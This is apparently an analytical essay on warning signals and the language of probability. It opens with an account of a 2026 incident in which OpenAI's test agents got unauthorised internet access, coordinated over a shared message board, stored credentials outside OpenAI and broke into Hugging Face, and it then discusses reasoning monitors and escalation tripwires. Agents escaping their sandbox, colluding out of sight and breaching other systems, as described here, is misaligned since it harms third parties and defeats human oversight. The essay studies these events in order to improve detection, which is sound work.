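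| 11–13 July | An AI system was breaking into Hugging Face | Hugging Face | It removed the intruder and published a notice on 16 July |
| 19 July | Someone was using credentials in unusual ways inside OpenAI | OpenAI's security staff, after an automatic alert | They began stopping the tests and connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July |

OpenAI took about eight weeks from the first sighting to understand what its agents had done. It connected them to the Hugging Face break-in nine days after they first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, and four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. In between, on 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

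Hugging Face and OpenAI each had part of the evidence. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack by an autonomous AI system, but the company did not know whose model was behind it. OpenAI knew that its agents had misbehaved but not where they had gone. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside OpenAI, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. Once the companies shared their findings, they linked the two cases within the day. This supports creating some standing arrangement for sharing such signals.

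OpenAI's failure to pool the evidence was only part of the problem. The responders on 27 June had discovered that agents were using a message board, yet eight days later the leaders in charge of incident response did not know it existed. This fits the example of five teams with one clue each. But the June responders had also recognised the signal and decided that it was not serious enough to stop the test. They might have decided differently if they had learned, through better pooling, about the unauthorised internet access that had occurred in May.

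They also had a plausible innocent explanation. Agents in a test of hacking ability are supposed to probe for weaknesses, so a network scan could look like an agent doing its job. The same reasoning could explain the next alert, much as one set of leaked questions can produce three false alarms. It explained the internet access less well, because OpenAI had tried to prevent it.

In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, security engineer Horatau (2026) calls the episode a major failure of security operations, because OpenAI let every agent reach a shared service that was connected to the network. On this view, OpenAI should have assumed from the start that agents would break out, with no need for subtle signals. That is a fair criticism of the design, but it doesn't explain why people who saw the breakouts for weeks let the tests continue.

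### What OpenAI says it could have caught

OpenAI published two accounts on the same day, and they differ slightly on the early signals. The technical report says that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The shorter account, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says that they "should have", and admits to weaknesses in how the company escalated early signs. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, the two independent organisations that reviewed the incident, to look only at 7 to 13 July, so the evidence about May and June comes from OpenAI alone.

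OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it had not been running them on these tests. It says the monitoring it had in place by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

This is plausible, since the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had used hindsight during its investigation to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour, so they should do well on this case. The claim also covers only detection. The security team would need the false alarm rate as well to know how much to trust an alert.

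### Does more collection help?

Monitoring everything, as OpenAI is moving toward doing, would catch more real signals but also bring in more noise. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company monitors 100,000 agent runs a day, of which 10 are dangerous. The monitor catches eight of them and gives a false alarm on 1% of the rest, so staff receive about 1,008 alerts, only eight of them real. If the company monitors twice as many runs, it will catch twice as many dangerous ones, but staff will have twice as many alerts to read, and each alert will be no more likely to be real. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% instead would help more, because staff would have only about 108 alerts to read, still including all eight real ones.

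Automation can do some of this sorting. Hugging Face uses AI to separate real signals from what it calls "daily noise", and it found the break-in by noticing that several signals fitted together. It then had AI go through more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder, which it says took hours instead of the usual days. The attackers had still spread through several of its internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week. Automated sorting also carries a risk, because if one AI model filters every alert, anything it overlooks will be missed everywhere.

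### Lists drawn up beforehand

To deal with noise, warning analysts of Grabo's generation drew up indicator lists in advance, listing the steps a hostile state would probably take before attacking. The evacuation of Soviet families from Egypt and Syria in October 1973 is the sort of event such a list would include. An indicator becomes a tripwire if the list also states what people must do when it appears.

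OpenAI is now writing something similar. Its planned triggers for escalation include agents trying to get around the limits of their environment, communicating with each other without permission and circumventing another company's security. An internal team saw at least the first two in late May. With such a list, that team could have reported the behaviour without first working out what it meant. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, whereas on 27 June the default was to carry on. The new rule will delay some research whenever an alarm is hard to rule out.

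A list of indicators also lets people decide how much weight to give each one before they have a reason to explain it away. They can estimate how often a harmless model would do the same thing and check the estimate against old records. If nearly every agent in a hacking test scans the network, scanning shouldn't be on the list for hacking tests.

A list can't supply a base rate, and its items are seldom independent. A large military exercise can match a dozen items at once, as Egypt's appeared to in 1973, and someone who counts each match as separate evidence will be far too sure that war is coming. Lists also tend to describe the last disaster. OpenAI's triggers would have caught what its agents did in May, June and July because they closely match it, but the company says that "future incidents may not resemble this one". Staff therefore need a way to report behaviour that worries them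 even when it matches nothing on the list.

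## What do readers hear in "likely", "possible" and "cannot rule out"?

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies assessed whether the Soviet Union's allies would invade Yugoslavia, whose communist leaders had broken with Moscow. They concluded that an attack that year "should be considered a serious possibility". About twenty specialists had worked on the draft, the Board of National Estimates had reviewed it, and a committee of all the agencies had approved the final text.

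The most important readers were probably the State Department's policy planners. A few days later their chairman asked Kent, who sat on the board, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, because he and his staff had read the phrase as meaning considerably lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant. One had meant about 20%, another 80%, and the rest were in between.

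They had all approved the same sentence, with the words "serious possibility", without noticing that they disagreed about what it meant. If they had had to write down a number, they would have discovered this in the meeting. The disagreement troubled Kent at least as much as the planners' misreading. This was the 29th estimate his office had issued, and he wondered whether the board had spent five months agreeing on judgements its members did not share. No invasion came, but that doesn't show who was right, since an event with a 65% chance fails to happen about one time in three.

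### Kent's table and his rule about "possible"

Kent and another board member, Max Foster, tried to give such words fixed meanings. They first assigned odds to 11 expressions, but the evidence could not support such fine distinctions. On the second attempt they started from the numbers and settled on five bands, from "almost certain" (93%, give or take about 6) down to "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take about 5).

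They left "possible" out of the table, and Kent explained why with a horse race. Any of the ten horses at the start could possibly win, even one with almost no chance, so a gambler learns nothing about the odds from the word. He wanted analysts to reserve it for important matters whose odds they could not estimate, where it might prompt the reader to make contingency plans. They were never to modify it, because an analyst who writes "serious possibility" or "distinct possibility" is hinting at odds without having worked them out. Kent also warned that readers who meet too many trivial "possibles" will stop paying attention to the word.

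"Could" has a similar problem. In the estimates of Kent's time, "the Soviets could develop such a radar" might mean that this was possible, or only that they had the ability and nobody had seen them using it. Similarly, "this model could help a novice make a weapon" may be a claim about the model's ability, which testers can investigate, or a prediction about what novices will do.

Kent admitted one weakness in his table. A 30% chance of something important is highly significant, but the table's word for it is "improbable", which sounds more dismissive than the writer intends. His only advice was to add a few words. This matters for AI because a danger can deserve a response even when its probability is far below 50%.

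*The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, published alongside Kent's essay, reports David Wark's survey of how well 240 intelligence analysts and 63 officials on policy staffs agreed on the meaning of such words. Wark counted a consensus when at least 70% of answers fell within 10 percentage points of the most common one. "Probably" passed easily, since the analysts' most common answer was 75% and 90% of them were close to it. "Possibly", "could" and "might" all failed. The most common answer for each was 50%, but Wark recorded anyone who marked a range at its midpoint, so 50% could mean even odds or no idea of the odds. Most answers for "serious possibility" ranged from 25% to 95%.

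### The case for the poets

Kent called his opponents "poets" and admitted that he meant it as mild disapproval. One of them accused him of giving language "a bogus precision" through artificial definitions. The poets defended sentences such as "Khrushchev may well have had this in the back of his mind". An analyst might suspect this without having the evidence to write "probably". If the rules forbid "may well", the analyst must either overstate the case or leave it out, and the reader loses a hint that might have been useful.

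They also argued, and Kent regretfully agreed, that there are probably as many poets among readers as among writers, and that such readers will miss the meaning of a carefully chosen word. A writer who aims only to give the general idea may therefore succeed more often than one who tries hard to be exact.

A former analyst makes a modern version of the case in The Cipher Brief, calling the current American scale restrictive and cumbersome and saying that analysts seldom consult it. The analyst writes that the best work is often a quick email or phone call, and recalls debates about whether something was "likely" or "very likely" when the customer needed to know only that it was "likely, and more than probable". But the American scale gives "likely" and "probable" the same range, so a reader who knew the scale could not make sense of that phrase. The complaint about speed is still fair, because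 a scale doesn't help much if people abandon it whenever they are in a hurry.

### The American and British scales

American analysts now follow *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203. It comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. British analysts use the Probability Yardstick, a scale that belongs to the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) and appears in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

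| Kent's table | US scale (ICD 203) | British scale (PHIA yardstick) |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain: 87–99% | Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95% to under 100% |
| | Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% |
| Probable: 63–87% | Likely: 55–80% | Likely or probable: 55–75% |
| Chances about even: 40–60% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40% to under 50% |
| Probably not: 20–40% | Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% |
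| | Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% |
| Almost certainly not: 2–12% | Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0% to 5% |

Each American band starts where the previous one ends, while the British bands are approximate and have gaps between them. An American analyst can call a 50% chance "roughly even", but the British scale has no term for exactly 50%. American analysts may also use a second set of terms, such as "remote" instead of "almost no chance", though ODNI strongly discourages mixing the two sets.

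The two scales disagree most just below even odds. An American analyst who puts the chance of an event at 42% should call it "unlikely", while a British analyst with the same judgement should call it a "realistic possibility". The British term also breaks Kent's rule against putting an adjective in front of "possibility". Unlike "serious possibility", it has a definition, but the definition helps only readers who know it.

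Neither scale includes an unqualified "possible", "could" or "cannot rule out". The British guidance discourages sentences such as "if X were to occur then Y might happen", because they imply a judgement without making it clear. Both governments also have analysts rate their confidence in the evidence separately from the likelihood.

Official definitions of probability terms don't always match how people use them. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2017), Ho, Budescu and colleagues built alternative scales from the meanings people gave the terms. Readers understood these better than the official scales of the time, including those of the US National Intelligence Council and the UK's Defence Intelligence. The British government says it used academic research to match its current terms to an average reader's understanding.

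### Words, numbers or both

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, also attaches percentages to terms such as "very likely". The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues showed people eight sentences from IPCC reports containing these terms. One group could click on a link to the IPCC's definitions, and another saw the numbers in brackets beside each term. On average, people's interpretations were consistent with the definitions 27% of the time with the link and 40% with the brackets, according to a summary in *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019). People clicked on the link only about one time in eight.

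Even 40% is low, and the IPCC's overlapping definitions may be part of the reason. "Likely" means anything above 66%, so it includes everything the panel also calls "very likely".

Wintle and colleagues ran a similar experiment with the American scale, whose bands don't overlap. They recruited 924 members of the public, just over half of them in Australia, and gave them eight sentences from US intelligence reports. Participants said what range of probabilities they thought the writers had meant, and the researchers measured how much each answer overlapped with the official range. For example, the official range for "very unlikely" is 5–20%. An answer of 1–15% shares 10 of the 19 points that the two ranges cover together, an overlap of 53%.

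| How readers could see the official numbers | Average overlap with the official range |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 32% |
| By clicking on a link to a table | 39% |
| By holding the mouse over the term | 40% |
| In brackets beside the term | 66% |

Only about half of the readers who had to click or use the mouse to see the definitions ever did so, although the instructions told them how. This suggests that many readers would not look up a definition of "likely" in an appendix. The measure of agreement is rather harsh, because readers score lower if they give a narrow range inside the official one. A later reanalysis with a more lenient measure found better agreement overall, but the brackets helped just as clearly.

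Numbers might help so much that writers don't need the words at all. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) compared words alone, numbers alone and both together. Its 1,202 participants in Canada and the United States read an invented intelligence report about 1,000 displaced civilians. Some read that it was "likely" that half would survive, some that there was a 60% to 90% chance, and some read both. Other versions used "unlikely", or described half the civilians dying. Everyone had first seen the NATO scale that the terms came from, although some of those who got only words saw it without the percentages.

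Numbers, with or without words, produced better agreement with the scale than words alone. Adding words to the numbers brought no further benefit.

The online survey tested members of the public, but experts can misunderstand these phrases too. The policy planners of 1951 were experts who read the Yugoslavia estimate closely, and they still misunderstood it. Ministers, unlike survey respondents, can ask questions, but the planners learned of their mistake only because their chairman happened to ask.

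### Do numbers make officials reckless?

In survey experiments with national security professionals, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser found that those who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information (*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, 2017). Some officials worry about the opposite effect, that a number will make a guess look scientific and embolden leaders to gamble on it.

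When the professionals had to estimate probabilities themselves, however, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who were already the least accurate. Numbers therefore seem to make readers more careful but writers less careful, so people who write warnings need some practice before using them. The practice might not take long, since Friedman's *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of 1,894 national security officials, found that two minutes of training significantly improved their judgements.

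### Equal odds, opposite advice

Words of probability also affect which outcome people think about. "It is possible" draws attention to the event happening, and "it is doubtful" to it not happening, even when both speakers have the same odds in mind. Psychologists call this directionality. When researchers ask why something is "possible", people give reasons it would happen, and when researchers ask why it is "doubtful", people give reasons it would not.

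*Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) describes an experiment about a patient considering a controversial new migraine treatment. Nearly all the participants who read that there was "some possibility" that it would help advised her to try it, compared with only a third of those who read that it was "quite uncertain" that it would help. People understand both phrases to mean a chance of roughly 30% to 35%. Among participants who saw only numbers, 58% recommended the treatment.

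An attack with a 42% probability is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one. The American term prompts readers to think of reasons why the attack will not come, while the British term prompts them to think of reasons why it will. Someone reading a report from each government could easily conclude that the two disagree.

A company that wants to calm a minister and a campaigner who wants to alarm one can describe the same evidence honestly and get different reactions. The company might say "it is doubtful" that an AI model could help a novice, and the campaigner might say "there is some possibility" that it could, yet both phrases may stand for the same odds. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that words conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than they conveyed the probability,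 and that numbers did the reverse.

In *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (2024), Thaler, Toma and Wang found that people use words strategically when they want to persuade, both in an experiment on probabilities and in one where academic researchers described the results of economics papers to government policymakers. An expert who believes the chance is 57% would be lying if they said 66%, but can truthfully say "probable" and let the audience imagine something higher. A decision-maker who receives only words can guard against this by asking for the number.

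### "Could" and the worst case

Teigen and colleagues found a further problem by asking about outcomes instead of probabilities. They told people that in a test of 100 batteries, the shortest-lived had lasted 1.5 hours and the longest-lived 3.5 hours. People typically said that a battery *will* last 1.5 hours and that it *can* last 3.5 hours, even when as few as 5% to 10% of the batteries had lasted that long. People interpreted "could", "may" and "possible" the same way as "can". The effect was quite robust and persisted when people could see a graph of the results.

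But people give much higher figures when researchers ask them to put a percentage on these words. In Wark's survey, the most common answer for "could" was 50%. A minister who reads that an AI-assisted attack "could shut hospitals for a month" may therefore picture the worst case and also give it about an even chance. The writer may have meant only that a month was the longest shutdown anyone could imagine.

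"Unlikely" misleads in the other direction. When people have to name an "unlikely" outcome, they tend to choose one more extreme than anything yet observed, whose real chance is close to zero. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes an experiment in which putting a number before the word partly corrected this. With "unlikely (20% chance)", people still favoured outcomes at or beyond the end of the observed range, but with "20% chance (unlikely)", their answers fell about evenly above and below the correct one. Readers seem to give more weight to whatever comes first, so a warning that uses both should start with the number.

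### What "cannot rule out" conveys

Several AI companies added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that a model would help novices develop biological weapons. Taken literally, "cannot rule out" means only that the chance is above zero. In the earlier example where 2% of models were dangerous, a tester could truthfully say "we cannot rule out danger" after a clean test (about a 0.5% chance of danger), after one alarm (about 14%) or after two independent alarms (about 57%).

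None of the experiments above tested "cannot rule out". Wark did not include it, and Wintle and colleagues used only "likely", "unlikely", "very likely" and "very unlikely". Teigen lists "it cannot be ruled out" among phrases too indeterminate to be useful, but that assessment is based on the judgement of Alan Barnes, who ran a Canadian intelligence unit's trial of numerical probabilities. We can therefore only infer what readers hear in the phrase.

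The phrase "cannot rule out" probably directs attention towards the danger. Despite its negative wording, it means that the event has not been excluded, so it works much like "possible". People also usually use it about extreme outcomes rather than minor ones. Some readers will also suspect an understatement. Doctors sometimes say a tumour is "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is, and patients often realise this. A minister may likewise assume that a company would not mention weapons unless it were seriously worried.

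Other readers will probably ignore "cannot rule out". Someone who has seen the phrase in many documents, with no disaster afterwards, may take it for a lawyer's precaution. Kent feared that overuse would have the same effect on "possible". People who think AI dangers are inflated can rightly object that the phrase alarms some readers, and people who think the dangers are neglected can rightly object that others dismiss it.

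"We cannot rule out that the model helps novices" is also ambiguous. It might mean that the model did worryingly well on the tests, which is evidence of danger, or that the tests were too weak to show anything. An executive might delay a release in the first case and pay for better tests in the second.

"Cannot rule out" still has its uses. Kent would have allowed something like it, if used rarely, for an important danger whose odds nobody can estimate. It also works well beside a number. Teigen suggests telling people that sea level will very likely (a 90% chance) rise by 60 to 90 centimetres, but that a lower or higher rise cannot be ruled out. Readers can then tell that the lower and higher rises together have about a 10% chance.

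Researchers could test this directly and at little cost by giving groups of executives the same evaluation results, each with a different phrase ("we cannot rule out", "it is possible" or "about a 10% chance"), then asking each group what odds they took the wording to mean and what they would do.

### Do numbers give false precision?

The British government, like others who prefer words to numbers, argues that readers might take a figure such as 55% to be more precise than it is, because most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data. This objection is stronger for AI, since there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate the chance of one.

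Giving a range partly solves the problem of numbers implying too much precision. "Between 10% and 30%" implies no more precision than "unlikely", and it shows the reader how unsure the writer is. Mandel and Irwin gave their participants ranges, so the benefits they found don't depend on a single exact figure. The vague wording of the 1951 board's judgement hid a gap of 60 percentage points between its members.

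Before the American raid on Osama bin Laden's compound in 2011, the deputy director of the CIA put the chance that bin Laden was there at 60%, and other analysts put it at 40%, according to KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014). President Barack Obama later called it "a 55-45 situation". He knew from these figures that his advisers disagreed, and by how much, even if the figures were guesses and left him near a coin toss. If one adviser had said "probable" and another "a serious possibility", he might have thought they agreed.

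There is also evidence that fine distinctions in probability can contain information that words lose. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2017), Friedman, Baker and colleagues took 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament and rounded them to the broad ranges that common expressions represent, which made the forecasts less accurate. But events soon settled the tournament's questions, so forecasters could learn from their mistakes. Nobody gets that practice in estimating the chance that an AI system escapes human control, so a figure such as 13% for that chance would deserve less trust.

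Barnes's trial shows that the resistance can fade. From 2004 to 2011 his unit put numbers beside its words, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Analysts objected at first, especially to percentages, because readers might take them for measurements. Barnes reported that the analysts got used to the numbers and that the estimates received more attention. He was assessing his own reform, so his account deserves some caution, but it shows that a working intelligence unit could use numbers for eight years.

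The objection that numbers give false precision is right when the writer has no basis for even a wide range. An invented number would then mislead readers, and it would be more honest to write that the danger is possible but nobody can estimate the odds. But people who say they have no idea of the odds can often give a rough range. A tester who refuses to give a figure might readily agree that the chance is between 1% and 50%, which an executive would find useful.

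### The Five Eyes statement

On 22 June 2026, the heads of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning to business leaders, *The AI shift in cyber risk*. It says that the most advanced AI models "are anticipated to exceed current industry expectations" and to transform both cyberattack and defence. It adds, "The timeline is not years, it is months."

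The agencies gave no likelihood for this forecast. "Anticipated" is on neither the American nor the British scale, and the sentence doesn't make clear who anticipates it. Kent disliked "we anticipate" as a substitute for "we expect" and hoped it would disappear from estimates. Respondents to Wark's survey reached no consensus on the meaning of "expect". The agencies were definite only that "breaches will occur", which was true long before AI.

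The agencies also did not say what would happen within months, so the time scale is unclear. News organisations and one of the signatories' own agencies understood it differently.

| Who | What they took to be months away, or close |
|---|---|
| Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) | AI "capable of crippling governments and businesses" |
| Euronews' *Five Eyes warn of cyber threat ‘within months’* (2026) | Models that could wreak havoc on governments and businesses |
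| CyberScoop | Public availability of such models |
| ASD's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026) | The point at which assumptions about cyber risk go out of date |

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) is the parent body of one of the signatories. Its reading is by far the mildest, and it matches a sentence near the end of the agencies' statement. The statement does not use the words "crippling" or "havoc", and it also describes how AI would improve defence. The journalists seem to have taken "could" to mean the extreme outcome, as people tend to. But their readings were natural, because the agencies had put their line about months directly after a forecast about more powerful models.

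In the agencies' defence, they were calling for action, not writing a formal intelligence estimate. They told leaders what to do, which the 1990 Yugoslavia estimate had not, and advice such as installing security updates faster makes sense at almost any level of risk. The missing likelihood matters more for expensive decisions. The agencies also urged companies to deal with old, unsupported systems, and a board deciding whether to replace one this year or in three years would want to know what threat to expect, how soon and how likely it is. Without those details, nobody can check later whether the forecast was right, so the board will not know how much to trust the next one.

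## How should the likelihood of a danger be kept apart from confidence in the evidence?

Suppose testers tell an executive there is a 20% chance that a new model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. The executive can't tell from the figure whether it is based on one afternoon's quiz or months of trials. Analysts call the strength of the evidence and reasoning behind a likelihood "analytic confidence", and it can change what the executive should do.

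If the testers have had only an afternoon, another week of testing might change the 20% estimate a lot. Suppose there is a one in four chance that it rises to 65% and a three in four chance that it falls to 5%. The weighted average is still 20% (0.25 × 65 + 0.75 × 5), so thin evidence doesn't justify reporting a lower number. The executive still has good reason to hold the release for a week, because they would probably go ahead at 5% and refuse at 65%. But if several teams have worked for months and nobody can think of a test that would change the estimate, waiting gains nothing, and the executive has to decide whether a one in five chance is acceptable.

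### Official definitions

Under the American standards, likelihood is the chance of an event or development. Confidence depends on the basis for that judgement, including the logic, the quantity and quality of the sources, and the analyst's understanding of the topic. ODNI forbids analysts to state a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Instead of "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely", they can write that an attack is unlikely, then say how confident they are and why in a new sentence.

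The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps confidence separate from its percentage scale for likelihood. It rates the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement among experts as low, medium or high, then combines the two ratings into a level of confidence.

The American system has not worked well. In a paper written in 2019 and released in 2024, the National Intelligence University, which educates US intelligence staff, reports that most agencies used three levels of confidence (high, moderate and low) but disagreed about the criteria for them. Analysts appeared to choose "moderate" by default, and senior readers were confused. The system has struggled partly because good evidence tends to raise both likelihood and confidence, so people find it hard to see what the confidence rating adds.

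It can make sense to call something almost certain while having low confidence in that judgement, although the university considers this combination nonsensical. Its example is analysts who write that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow and then say they have low confidence in this. In 2007 the director of the CIA, Michael Hayden, told President George W. Bush something very similar. Analysts were virtually certain that a reactor at al-Kibar in Syria was part of a weapons programme, since they could see little other purpose for it. But they could not find the rest of the programme, such as a plant for extracting bomb material, so Hayden gave the judgement low confidence. This affected Bush's decision not to bomb the site, because his policy required an imminent threat.

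### What confidence should tell a reader

The al-Kibar case comes from *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2018), which argues that a single confidence level mixes up three things a reader needs to know separately.

| Part of confidence | What the reader learns | A question for AI testers |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the evidence | How far the estimate rests on facts about this case, and how far on prior assumptions | Did you test this model, or are you reasoning from earlier ones? |
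| Range of reasonable opinion | How much well-informed people could disagree | What figures did your colleagues give? |
| Responsiveness to new information | How far the estimate could move with the time and money available | What could another two weeks change? |

The likelihood of a danger and confidence in the evidence for it can differ widely. An estimate of the chance of a global financial crisis within ten years is largely speculative, and experts will disagree about it. But another month of study probably won't change it much, so someone who has to decide this month can treat it as final.

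The hunt for Osama bin Laden shows why the last row matters. When officials told President Obama in autumn 2010 that bin Laden might be living in a compound in Abbottabad, he asked them to look for more evidence. By the following spring, they had run out of practical ways to get it. His advisers still disagreed about the odds that bin Laden was there, which the head of the CIA's bin Laden team put as high as 95%. According to Friedman and Zeckhauser, the only major element of uncertainty that had changed was the prospect of learning more, and that change was decisive.

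Standard decision theory partly supports the view that confidence levels are a distraction. If someone must choose today, a 20% chance counts the same whether the evidence for it is good or poor. Friedman and Zeckhauser accept this, but reply that many people think it wrong for a government to cause harm without concrete justification. That objection applies more strongly to a government bombing another country than to a company delaying its own product.

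To find out whether officials use these distinctions, researchers gave 223 national security professionals at the US National War College three scenarios, including a hostage rescue. Each scenario gave a probability and included one sentence on the three parts of confidence, which the researchers varied at random. All three parts influenced the answers, though the effect of reliability on support for action narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

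Officials were most willing to wait when the analysts said their estimate could change substantially. Average support for gathering more information was then above 5 on a seven-point scale, whether or not the analysts disagreed. When the estimate was unlikely to change, support was 5.0 if the analysts disagreed and 4.3 if they mostly agreed. The scenarios were short and nothing was at stake, but busy readers can evidently use an extra sentence about confidence in an estimate.

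### The Iraq estimate of 2002

In September 2002 several US senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons because they expected to vote soon on a resolution about Iraq. Such estimates typically take three to six months, but the agencies finished this one in under three weeks, drawing on papers they had already written. They did not send it to outside experts, who a senior official later said would only have been an "amen chorus".

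The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002) stated flatly, and with high confidence, that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons". The agencies had moderate confidence that Iraq did not yet have a nuclear weapon but was likely to have one by 2007 to 2009. They had low confidence in their ability to say when Saddam Hussein would use any of these weapons. They admitted having "little specific information" about Iraq's chemical stockpile, but in the same sentence put it at 100 to 500 metric tons, much of it added in the previous year. After the 2003 invasion, searchers found no such stockpile.

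The agencies had used a confidence scale and still misled their readers, partly because nobody had defined the scale. "High confidence" might have meant that a claim was 90% likely, or that it was 60% likely and nearly all the analysts agreed on that estimate. Friedman and Zeckhauser note that there was little discussion at the time about which meaning was intended.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded in its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) that the agencies had also rated their evidence too generously. Most of what analysts knew dated from before the 1991 Gulf War. Since then Iraq had bought equipment with both civilian and military uses, and had misled inspectors. The committee thought it reasonable to infer that Iraq might have kept some weapons, but not to state that it had them. Most of the reporting on mobile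 biological laboratories came from one source whom American intelligence had never been able to question directly. The committee found that the agencies had overstated the case that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and developing drones to spread biological agents. It considered their judgements on missiles reasonable.

Where the agencies did mention gaps, they suggested the truth might be worse. They wrote that they were probably seeing "only a portion" of Iraq's efforts because Iraq was good at hiding things. They did not add that a dormant programme would also leave little to see. AI testers make the same mistake when they attribute every clean result to evaluation awareness.

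Suppose the agencies had written: "Iraq probably has chemical weapons. Our confidence is low because nearly all our direct knowledge predates 1991 and we are inferring the rest from Iraq's past behaviour." The judgement would still have been wrong, which fits Jervis's view that better analysis would mainly have made the analysts less certain. But a senator could have seen which gaps in the evidence to ask about.

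The State Department's intelligence bureau was among the agencies that dissented from the estimate. It saw no compelling case that Iraq was pursuing a full nuclear weapons programme, and its objection appeared at the end of the key judgements. The estimate also repeated a foreign report that Niger planned to sell Iraq uranium. The bureau considered claims that Iraq was seeking African uranium "highly dubious", but while formatting the document, staff moved that comment into an annex about aluminium tubes, some 60 pages from the passage it disputed. The bureau's analysts told the committee that they hadn't noticed the move.

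The public saw even less of this doubt. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2004), the unclassified version left out the dissents by the State Department, the Department of Energy and the Air Force, and generally gave only what "most analysts" believed. It also left out the box of confidence levels.

The WMD Commission (2005), appointed by President Bush, concluded that US intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all" of their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons. It blamed poor intelligence collection, poor analysis, and a failure to make clear how much of the analysis rested on assumptions. The Senate committee attributed much of the error to groupthink and found no evidence that political pressure had caused it. Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA who had worked on the subject, later wrote that the analysts' biggest mistake was never rigorously asking themselves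 how confident they were.

### How far can readers trust a stated probability?

A writer who separates likelihood from confidence may still be too sure of both. In Friedman's study, 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who were attending four defence colleges, made 63,130 judgements. Every official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

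Statements that officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true less than 60% of the time. When officials were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. The pattern was similar for men and women, soldiers and civilians, and Americans and others. Officials were also overconfident when they used words, as only 68% of the statements they called "almost certain" were true.

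Friedman measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false). Someone who gives a statement 90% scores 0.01 if it is true and 0.81 if it is false, so lower is better. Anyone can score 0.25 by answering 50% every time. The officials averaged 0.28, and 68% of them did worse than 0.25. They could tell which statements were more likely to be true than others, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of that knowledge. 96% of them would have scored better by being less certain of every answer.

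They also tended to believe whichever possibility they were asked about. Friedman asked some of them for the chances that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, and others for the chances of the reverse. The two averages should add to 100%, but across 280 such questions they added to 110%. Someone who asks only "is this model dangerous?" may therefore get an answer that is too high. People who fear that AI dangers are being inflated can fairly cite this. It helps to also ask about alternative explanations, such as whether the model had memorised the answers.

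The same data show that officials are often too quick to rule things out, which should worry people who dismiss dangers. Statements that officials gave only a 10% chance turned out to be true 32% of the time. That figure depends on the mix of questions in the survey, so it doesn't mean that a catastrophe rated at 10% has a 32% chance.

In the two-minute training, officials read about how overconfident earlier participants had been. Those who received it averaged 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who did not, and nearly all of the improvement came from being more cautious. Each person took only one survey, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

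The study measured quick intuitions, and officials put more effort into real decisions than into a questionnaire. Careful work can even produce the opposite error, underconfidence. David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit and found that the analysts were right more often than their probabilities implied. Friedman's advice to treat a 90% judgement as closer to 60% seems sensible for a colleague's instant reaction in a meeting, but it would have made the Canadian forecasts less accurate. Before discounting a tester's figure, an executive should ask how the tester arrived at it and how accurate the tester's earlier figures were.

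### How a reassuring number can hide a weak argument

Very small probabilities need particular care. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that when a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, that figure assumes the report's argument is sound. Readers also have to allow for the possibility that the argument is flawed.

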